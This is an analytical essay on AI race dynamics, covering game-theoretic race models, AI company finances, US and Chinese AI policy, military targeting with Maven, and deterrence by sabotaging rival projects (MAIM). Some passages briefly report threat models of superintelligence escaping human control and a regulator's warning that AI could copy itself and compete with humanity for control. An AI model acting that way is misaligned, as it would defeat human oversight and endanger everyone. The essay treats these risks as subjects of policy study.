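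Luck mostly makes a race safer, because cutting corners does less to help a state win. It also affects whether states should keep their capabilities secret. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate, revealing capabilities raises the danger when m is above 6 and lowers it when m is below 6. States that learn they are far apart compete less hard, while states that learn they are close cut corners. The second effect is larger only in a decisive race, where m is high.

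Their example of dangerous secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, while it had 40 itself. The story fits the model, but a single case chosen as an illustration is weak evidence.

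Another finding, which probably matters more for AI, is that the race becomes riskier if the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster, for instance because every competitor runs dangerous tests along the way. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so it has less reason to be careful.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race that takes place over multiple periods. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn.

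First, safer technology can increase the total danger. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If each attempt to deploy the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster, neither state deploys anything until the one behind catches up or one of them masters the technology. Below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful version immediately. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely, even if the states settled on the safest equilibrium. The lesson for scientists is to share safety methods when rivals would deploy anyway, or when the methods remove most of the danger. A small improvement may do harm if it leads states that were holding back to deploy.

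Surprisingly, a close race can also be safer than an unequal one. A laggard that hates losing and has a fair chance of winning with crude technology will risk using it. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so it takes less risk. But if the laggard minds losing only moderately or is too weak to compete, it waits, and helping it catch up adds danger by starting a race. People seem to behave at least partly like this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants in a laboratory race who fell behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development.

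Stafford and colleagues warn against basing a general policy of widening or closing gaps on this, because a government would have to know which situation it was in. Reducing enmity is safer, since it never raises the risk in their model. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models another option, in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology in exchange for the leader's discoveries in other areas. Both may keep this bargain without anyone enforcing it, but when the rewards of winning are high, whether it works depends on the size of the gap.

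### When holding back pays

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the most pessimistic recent argument, that fear of catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race. It argues that a disaster would hurt both sides whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out when each side compares its options. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including Aguirre, conclude instead that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest if catastrophe is bad enough.

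A simplified version of their setup shows where the disagreement lies. Two equally capable states each value winning at 1, losing at 0 and catastrophe at −C. Racing has a 15% chance of catastrophe, the figure Roussel and colleagues use, and pausing has none.

- If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5.
- If one races alone, it gets 0.85 − 0.15C, and the state that paused gets −0.15C.
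- If both race, each gets 0.425 − 0.15C.

When the rival races, the term −0.15C appears whether a state races or pauses, so it cancels, and racing is better however terrible the catastrophe. When the rival pauses, the danger exists only if the state itself races, so pausing is better once C is above about 2.3. Fear of catastrophe can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but in this version it doesn't give a state a reason to pause alone. Greater fear also reduces how confident a state must be that its rival will pause. If C is 10, a state should pause whenever it sees more than a 27% chance that its rival will.

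Roussel and colleagues' full model also includes unequal states and uncertainty about who would win. When one state is far ahead and catastrophe would be severe enough, both may pause without needing to trust each other, because the leader expects to win anyway and the laggard has little to gain. When the states are nearly level and fear losing the race more than they fear catastrophe, both race. A leader may also pause while a laggard races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues judge that there is little room for a moratorium at present, but that this room is growing as fear of losing control of AI spreads.

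A pact between companies may not need enforcement either. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two companies adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate g, which is slower than a racing company. There is no danger until the leading company's capability passes the level that safety research can handle. After that, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both companies' profits. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. The result depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous racing is:

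- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and two companies that are level can't keep to a safe pace forever.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research half as fast as racing, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research is nine tenths as fast, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a company gives up less by keeping to the safe pace. Between the limits, the companies are in something like a stag hunt, and the threat that each will race if the other does can be enough to keep both at the safe pace.

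That threat works only if companies can see what their rivals are doing. AI companies keep some of their best models internal for a while, which would give a company that cheats time to build a lead. Fudenberg and Koh find that in part of the middle range, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and can't react to each other, so knowing that a rival is close only encourages them to cut corners. But when companies can react, knowing what rivals are doing also lets them punish cheating and reward restraint.

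Faster monitoring still isn't always better. *Racing to Ruin* models two companies that can't start again once they stop, and each suspects that the other may be the kind that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At moderate levels of trust, faster monitoring can at first make things worse, because each company would rather wait to see the other stop than stop first. Once monitoring is fast enough, stopping early becomes an equilibrium again.

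More competitors make restraint harder. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the same resources are divided among more firms, the firms put less into safety and more into speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Askell and colleagues had described how this can happen. A company may release a system it thinks is worse than none if it believes a rival's would be even worse.

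*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. It models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served the labs' joint interest, it would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1%. Requiring every lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without limiting its speed, would lower the risk only to 53.6%.

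Gan separates two reasons for the haste. Each lab wants the prize for coming first, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates (an externality). The prize accounts for 65% of the extra risk, averaged over the two orders of removing these causes. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only partway, so the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. Open publication would work much better in an ideal case where every lab shared each discovery immediately, because no lab could get ahead. Real labs would delay some results or keep them private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

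### What the models assume

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest to make racing labs put half of their computing power into research, so the model is not evidence that real labs do. It can only show what follows if the inputs are right.

All these models can refute the claim that self-interest always leads to a race, because one consistent counterexample is enough. They can also show which facts matter, such as how much the winner gains and how quickly rivals would notice cheating. But they can't establish which game the AI companies are actually playing, and small changes in the assumptions can reverse the advice drawn from them.

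Many of these models assume a single winner. Askell and colleagues point out that coming first is often no great advantage in business, since followers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. AI development may also have no end point, in which case rivals would compete repeatedly and have more reason to cooperate. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a smaller prize also makes a pause easier to sustain. The main reason to think AI might be different is recursive self-improvement, which could turn a small lead into a permanent one.

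Armstrong and colleagues also assume that each team knows exactly how much danger it accepts in return for speed. No AI company can measure this today. Some may cut safety too far without meaning to, and the company that most underestimates the danger will tend to cut the most, which makes it more likely to win. The real risk is therefore higher than in the models. But safety doesn't always slow a company down or reduce its sales, since customers may pay more for a product they can rely on.

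These models usually treat enmity as fixed, but in practice people can change it. A government that announces a race may increase enmity by convincing its rival that losing would be intolerable. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing technology, agreeing on aims or merging, and a merger would also leave fewer competitors.

Most of the models leave out enforcement, whether by courts and regulators or, between states, by threats of sabotage. Industries sometimes police themselves, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compare the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants for the companies that run them. Most observers consider the nuclear body more successful, perhaps because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose penalties.

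## What companies and researchers gain: evidence from spending and conduct

Anyone who models an AI race has to assume a value for winning, and company accounts give a rough idea of the real figure. Anthropic took in nearly $4.6 billion in all of 2025 (Business Standard, *Anthropic's IPO filings*) and $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*). OpenAI's revenue for that quarter was almost three times what it had been a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*).

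These numbers should be read with care because the two companies count revenue differently, and both often quote annualised revenue, which typically multiplies one month's sales by twelve. In October, investors learned that OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $50 billion, after press reports had put it at $70 billion (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*).

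Investors value Anthropic and OpenAI at many times their sales. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026 at $83 a share, in the largest stock-market debut on record. That price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, or 18 times its annualised revenue of $81 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its annualised revenue. Buyers at these prices are paying mostly for future business that some analysts doubt will come. The research firm New Constructs put Anthropic's value at $150 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*.

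The largest sums go into data centres. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* by the technology blogger Fitzgerald (2026). Some of this spending has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That equals eleven years of its revenue at October's pace.

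### What the wage bill is worth

The biggest market for AI is the work people are now paid to do. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income (the total earned from producing the country's output), according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* in International Business Times. If gross domestic income is about $32 trillion a year (a rounded assumption), employers spend roughly $15.9 trillion a year on labour.

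Suppose that AI takes over a fifth of this work, measured by pay, and that competition forces AI suppliers to charge only a quarter of the wages they replace. Their yearly revenue would be

$15.9 trillion × 0.2 × 0.25 ≈ $0.8 trillion,

which is about six times what Anthropic and OpenAI now earn together. Both fractions are guesses, and the answer depends on them almost entirely. If AI took over 5% of the work at a tenth of the wages, revenue would be $80 billion, less than the two companies already earn. If it took over everything at a quarter of the wages, revenue would be $4 trillion.

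The middle estimate looks small compared with the spending. Companies that invest $730 billion every year must eventually earn $730 billion a year just to replace equipment as it wears out, before they pay for electricity or staff. So the investment is profitable only if AI takes over more than a fifth of American work, sells well abroad, or does a lot of work that nobody does now. The estimate leaves out foreign sales and new work. It also holds wages fixed, although mass automation would probably lower them and so reduce what employers would pay for a machine.

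Companies could earn most of this money without superhuman AI. Most wages pay for work that ordinary people do, and a system as good as an ordinary worker could do that work. Companies still have a commercial reason to go further, because customers may prefer a better system and a superhuman one could do research that no company could hire people to do.

### Why losses can make sense

Investing this far ahead of revenue can be rational. Suppose an investor puts $100 billion into a developer that has a 90% chance of failing and a 10% chance of making the stake worth $2 trillion. The expected value is 0.1 × $2 trillion, or $200 billion, which is twice the investment, although the investor will probably lose all of it. A fund that holds hundreds of companies can accept that risk. Because shareholders have limited liability, the investor can't lose more than the $100 billion.

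Now suppose the same project has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs other people $50 trillion. The expected harm is $500 billion, five times the investor's expected profit, so the project is bad for the world overall even though it is still a good investment. Courts could order the developer to pay, but no company has $50 trillion.

The possibility of extinction has even less effect on what investors will pay. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi compares Anthropic's shares with its bonds and remarks that if the company kills everyone, the two "perform identically". Any other investment would perform the same in that case, so someone who thought extinction likely would have no financial reason to prefer other shares to Anthropic's. The high share price is therefore no evidence that investors think AI is safe.

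Most of the net loss of about $104 billion that Anthropic reported for the first nine months of 2026 is an accounting charge, which arose because investors held notes convertible into shares and the shares became more valuable. On its operations, the company made $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third. By June it had raised $141 billion and still held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. The main danger to its shareholders is its computing commitments, most of which it must pay for whether or not customers come.

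### Falling shares and falling prices

Investors became more doubtful in the autumn. After the third-quarter results, the largest technology companies lost nearly $900 billion of market value, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) of Google, Meta and Amazon was minus $45.2 billion for the quarter, down from $36.4 billion a year before. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4%. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, prospective buyers had thought in early October that Anthropic might be worth $2 trillion, but by then they were discussing $1.2–1.3 trillion.

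In a Bank of America survey that month, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months. But Anthropic then sold its shares above its initial price range, and they closed 17% higher on the first day. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that none of the 180 senior technology executives surveyed at large American companies that buy AI planned to cut their AI budget, though the interviews took place before the market fell. The slump has so far made investors warier without reversing the spending, but a longer one would make it harder to borrow and build.

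The price of AI itself has fallen much further. Processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance cost $17 at the end of 2024 and costs 50 cents now, a 97% drop, according to Morningstar figures in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, are on average only about four months behind the best closed ones.

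This probably pushes companies to improve their models faster, even though none of them can charge much for a new model for long. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue last quarter came from models less than six months old, so a company that stopped improving its models for a year could lose most of its sales. It would lose much less if its rivals stopped too, because its existing models would then stay competitive for longer.

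*Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions to build ever bigger models may not be the best sales pitch. Data from Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different models, are mixed. Open models handled more than half of its text in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of customers' spending. Customers apparently send routine work to cheap models and pay extra for the best one when a task is hard. That rewards a company for staying somewhat ahead of its rivals, which is a weaker incentive than one to build superhuman AI as soon as possible.

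### What spending can prove about motive

The spending shows that the people who control the money expect either to earn a great deal from AI or to lose a great deal if rivals build it and they don't. The accounts don't show which, because a company would order the same chips for either reason. The accounts also don't show that anyone is aiming for superhuman AI, because the same data centre can train a new model, answer customers' questions or choose which advertisements to display.

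Stated plans are better evidence on that point. In thezvi's reading of the filing, recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals without self-improvement. Companies may exaggerate. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) mentions critics who accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by warning how powerful they are. But a prospectus is more reliable than a blog post, because investors can sue over false statements in it.

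Spending also gives companies a motive they may not have had before. Anthropic now needs enough revenue to pay for its computing contracts, whatever its reasons for signing them.

### Curiosity and credit

Money doesn't explain why people worked on AI in the decades when it paid badly. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, described another motive at his security hearing in 1954: "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He said that people argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. In 1949 he had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but his objections weakened in 1951 when a much more elegant design appeared.

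Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, said much the same in 2015. In Raffi Khatchadourian's New Yorker article *The Doomsday Invention*, Bostrom asks Hinton why he continues with research that he expects governments to misuse. Hinton replies that he could give the usual arguments, but that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He later changed his mind about the danger. By the time he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about it, the methods he had helped to invent were widely used. He has since signed the petition for a ban on superintelligence.

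The remarks of two famous scientists don't show how common the motive is. It has at least two parts, curiosity and the desire for credit, which have different effects. Someone who is merely curious can enjoy a discovery no matter who makes it, and loses little by waiting. But a scientist who wants credit has to be first, which can produce a race even where there is no money to win.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis probably strengthens both motives. Nobody yet understands the proof, and a more capable model might be able to explain it. The credit went to a mathematician who worked at an AI company and had access to its model. Ambitious people in other fields can conclude that the next big result may go to whoever has the best AI, which gives them their own reason to want better models. In the long run, though, AI could weaken the desire for credit as a motive, because people may get little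 credit for asking a question if the AI supplies all the ideas.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI researchers have a further motive, because AI can help them build better AI. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It hopes the system will make advanced AI cheaper and could also work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI. The same project can therefore appeal to people who want profit or discoveries and to those mainly worried about safety. OpenAI adds that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

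According to the company's November figures, its agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, and their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled. The results vary a lot by type of work, as the following estimates from TechRadar and from Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) show.

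| Type of work | Tasks that agents completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement since March may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. But the researchers do find the agents useful. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 250 working days that would come to $600,000, though the cost to OpenAI is probably lower. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

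People still come up with most of the ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited humans with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Infobae also mentions a researcher who had no confidence that humans would keep their lead for long.

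OpenAI's conduct in August suggests how badly its researchers want computing power. In the week after the company put Astra under tighter security, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the kind of training OpenAI analysed. Other models' share rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Limiting one model may therefore do little to slow the whole programme if researchers can use the same chips for another.

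### Whether ownership blunts the profit motive

Both leading developers have unusual structures that are meant to keep investors from dictating what they do. The one Anthropic described in its October 2026 filing divides power in three, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains:

- Ordinary investors get one vote per share, but all of them together have only 49.9% of the vote on general matters.
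- The seven founders jointly control a single share that carries the other 50.1%. Each has one vote on how to use it.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another special share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board.

The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that they can't dismiss Amodei directly but can replace the directors who could. The business ethicist Kingston notes that directors chosen by the trust have made up a majority of the board since April 2026. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' returns against its stated mission and the interests of people it affects. The company warns investors that it may therefore delay or give up opportunities.

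An outside shareholder who wants Anthropic to go faster therefore can't force it to. But the founders can, and thezvi points out that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. The structure protects the founders equally whether they want to race or stop. It also doesn't reduce competitive pressure. Anthropic admits that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less careful rivals, and in thezvi's reading it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

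Personal wealth is a less obvious motive for the founders than their shares suggest. Each still holds shares worth nearly $20 billion at the listing price and sold about $280 million worth in the offering, based on the share counts in Financial Express' article on insiders' stakes, *Anthropic IPO*. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each of them about $4 billion. More money can't do much to improve the life of someone that rich. Influence over a world-changing technology probably matters more to them, and they can't give that away and keep running the company.

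OpenAI's history shows the risk of relying on formal powers. In November 2023 its nonprofit board, which had no duty to make money for shareholders, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and staff who owned valuable equity, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Three of the four directors who dismissed him left the board. Anthropic's investors have less formal power than OpenAI's board had then, but Anthropic's staff also own shares, and the listing is expected to make thousands of them millionaires on paper.

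In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation by appointing its directors. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security. On paper, this is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance interests. But the foundation also received about a quarter of the company's equity, so it gains financially as the company it is supposed to restrain grows.

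Companies sometimes act against their immediate commercial interest. OpenAI shelved a model in September for failing its safety standards, and Altman said that month that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", citing safety concerns. The decision to wait is harder to interpret, because OpenAI was also trailing Anthropic in revenue and may have expected a better price later.

### Employees who resigned

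Several people have left these companies over safety. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

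A resignation is better evidence of sincere worry than a public statement, because the person gives up a well-paid job and perhaps valuable shares. The person has also seen how the company works. But a resignation can't show that the worry is justified, or how many colleagues share it. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and those who stay aren't necessarily reassured. The same newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

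Leaving one developer doesn't imply opposition to building superhuman AI either. When Jan Leike quit OpenAI in May 2024, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and within weeks he joined Anthropic. In October 2026, Bengio urged everyone who puts safety first to leave the frontier companies altogether. If they left, the companies would lose skilled people, but also the employees most likely to object from inside.

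## What governments and armed forces gain: evidence from official policy

A company that falls behind in AI loses money, but a government may fear for its country's safety, and that fear could keep a race going even if AI stopped being profitable. However, a country could compete hard to put existing AI to use in factories, offices and armies while ignoring the race to build superintelligence.

### American policy

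The main American policy document is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which declares a race for "global dominance" in AI. It assumes that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The plan calls for the United States to have the most powerful AI systems in the world, but it identifies slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as the main bottleneck today. Under the plan, intelligence agencies are to gather information on foreign frontier AI projects and compare how quickly rival armed forces and spy agencies adopt AI.

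In September 2025, The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) described the Trump administration as more sceptical about AGI than the Biden administration, whose chip controls reportedly aimed in part to secure a lead in it. By November 2026, Trump was telling reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd reported in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (2026). SI stands for superintelligence, but according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the administration now uses the term for AI in general because Trump thinks that "artificial" means fake. So official talk of an "SI race" doesn't show that the government is trying to build superhuman AI.

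The military's plans are more specific. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered an "AI-first" force in a strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself. He listed seven projects, including these:

- Agent Network develops AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
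- Swarm Forge tests new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- GenAI.mil gives commercial models to three million soldiers and civilian staff.

None of the seven is an attempt to build superhuman AI. The department mostly wants to use what companies have already built. But it also wants the newest models within 30 days of their public release. It treats this as a main criterion when it buys AI, which rewards companies for staying at the frontier.

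Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification rules among the possible "blockers" and set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not fixed by law. Mathematical models of races predict that competitors will cut precautions, and Hegseth ordered this in writing. His order is good evidence of the leadership's priorities, though it doesn't prove what officers then did.

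### Maven and the strike on Minab

The best-known recent use of military AI is Maven, software from the company Palantir that combines surveillance data and helps officers find targets. It helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is a target every 86 seconds. Working around the clock, 21 officers could still have spent half an hour checking each one. But slow checks remove much of the advantage of a fast system, so commanders are under pressure to check less.

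One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so nobody outside it can tell how much the software was to blame.

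The competing accounts are compatible. Software can work as designed and still recommend the wrong building because its data are old. A person who approves the strike will catch the mistake only if they have newer information or time to look for it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warned in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

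Maven shows that armed forces can gain speed from AI that is far from superhuman, although a thousand strikes in a day is not the same as winning a war. Armed forces would keep this gain under a ban on superintelligence, so the wish for better targeting is a better explanation for the race to apply AI than for a race to build superintelligence.

The military case for superintelligence itself rests on weapons that nobody has built. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine AI that could cripple a country's infrastructure with one cyberattack. It might also make the oceans "transparent", so nuclear submarines could no longer hide, or design a missile shield that stopped any retaliation. They regard superintelligence mainly as a way to speed up all later military research. The cyberweapon is the most plausible of these because Mythos broke into classified American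 systems. The others would also have to overcome physical limits and a rival's attempts to counter them.

### Which race China is running

Most of the evidence suggests that China's government is racing to apply AI. The "AI Plus" strategy it published in August 2025 doesn't mention AGI. *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that AI has reached more than 80% of key industries and that the plan for 2026–2030 prioritizes uses such as mining and disaster response. The 80% figure comes from the government's own planning agency and is weak evidence of how much work AI does in those industries, but it shows what officials want to be judged on. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likewise describes officials as focused on domestic use that they can monitor and steer.

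China has a domestic reason to develop AI, because its population is shrinking and ageing and it needs machines to replace retiring workers, according to a New York Times report summarised in enikos.gr's *Το σχέδιο του για να κατακτήσει το μέλλον της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*. China also gains influence abroad by giving AI models away. People have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times, and Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that this reach strengthens China's bid to lead the writing of international AI rules through a new organisation, WAICO.

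There is also evidence on the other side. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions who talk about AGI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes Chinese work towards AGI through robots and other machines that learn by acting in the physical world. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI was the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. Officials have also considered the dangers of superintelligence. In 2025 the cyberspace regulator warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, copy itself and compete with humanity for control.

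It is also hard to tell how much of China's strategy is a choice. Brookings attributes the strategy partly to policy and partly to a shortage of chips and money. A country that lacks the means to race for superintelligence will look much like one that doesn't want to, so China's present conduct is weak evidence of what it would do with ten times as many chips.

One decision suggests that poverty is not the only reason. After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing limited imports of them to protect its own chipmakers. If Beijing had expected superintelligence within a few years, and thought it would decide the balance of power, it would probably have bought every chip it could get. Washington would hardly have allowed the sale if it had believed the same thing.

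### Chips

The shortage is severe. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. With equally good software, a training job that used all of Colossus 2 for three months would take about three and a half years at the Chinese site. The comparison covers only two sites, and developers can spread their work over several, but it gives some idea of what a Chinese crash programme would have to overcome.

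Chinese companies have partly got around the shortage by renting chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times.

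The rule should slow Chinese developers for a while, but it also makes an agreement harder to reach. Xi Jinping is pushing for a Chinese AI industry that needs no foreign suppliers, and every new restriction gives him another reason. If he succeeds, the United States will lose its best means of slowing China. The controls also make American talk about safety look self-serving to Beijing. Amodei's proposal for a worldwide slowdown included keeping the export controls, and an analyst at the research firm Omdia told the Guardian that China saw such calls as an attempt to lock in America's lead, as summarised in enikos.gr's *Κίνα*.

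### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They expect states to restrain each other without trusting each other. A state that rushes to build superintelligence may lose control of it and endanger everyone, or it may keep control and could then dominate its rivals. Either way, the rivals have good reason to sabotage the project, first by secretly corrupting its training runs and, if that fails, by attacking its data centres. Every state knows this, so none should dare to rush to build superintelligence.

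They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war. They think the leading powers are already in this position.

A rough calculation shows what the threat requires. Let p be the chance that a rival's project, if left alone, will end in dominance or disaster, and q the chance that sabotage would stop it. Let L be the loss if nobody stops it, and C the expected cost of sabotage, including retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile when

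p × q × L > C.

If L is 100, C is 10 and q is 0.5, a state should act once p is above 20%. But if better security reduces q to 0.1, p would have to be above 100%, which is impossible, so the threat is not credible. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend openness about data centres, which makes p easier to judge, and building them far from cities, which lowers C because an attack would kill fewer people.

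*Against racing to AGI* accepts that deterrence could prevent a race but objects that it risks military escalation. If developers became very good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, missile strikes would be the only option left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. In the calculation above, missiles would raise q again, but also C. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt superintelligence development, set out the changes the proposal would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

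Judging p may be the hardest part. Progress towards superintelligence is harder to see than a missile test because it happens inside computers that also do ordinary work. A state could attack a harmless project or notice a dangerous one too late. Governments have acted on mistaken intelligence in earlier arms races.

Events since 2025 count against the claim that MAIM is already in force. OpenAI has announced a date for an automated AI researcher, and Anthropic has described recursive self-improvement to investors. If the threat of sabotage deterred such plans, companies would presumably not advertise them. China's public response has been editorials and diplomacy. There may be secret sabotage, but a threat can't deter people who don't know about it. More likely, China's leaders don't yet think p is high. In that case, deterrence might still appear later, when there would be less time to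 agree on its rules.

### The Manhattan Trap

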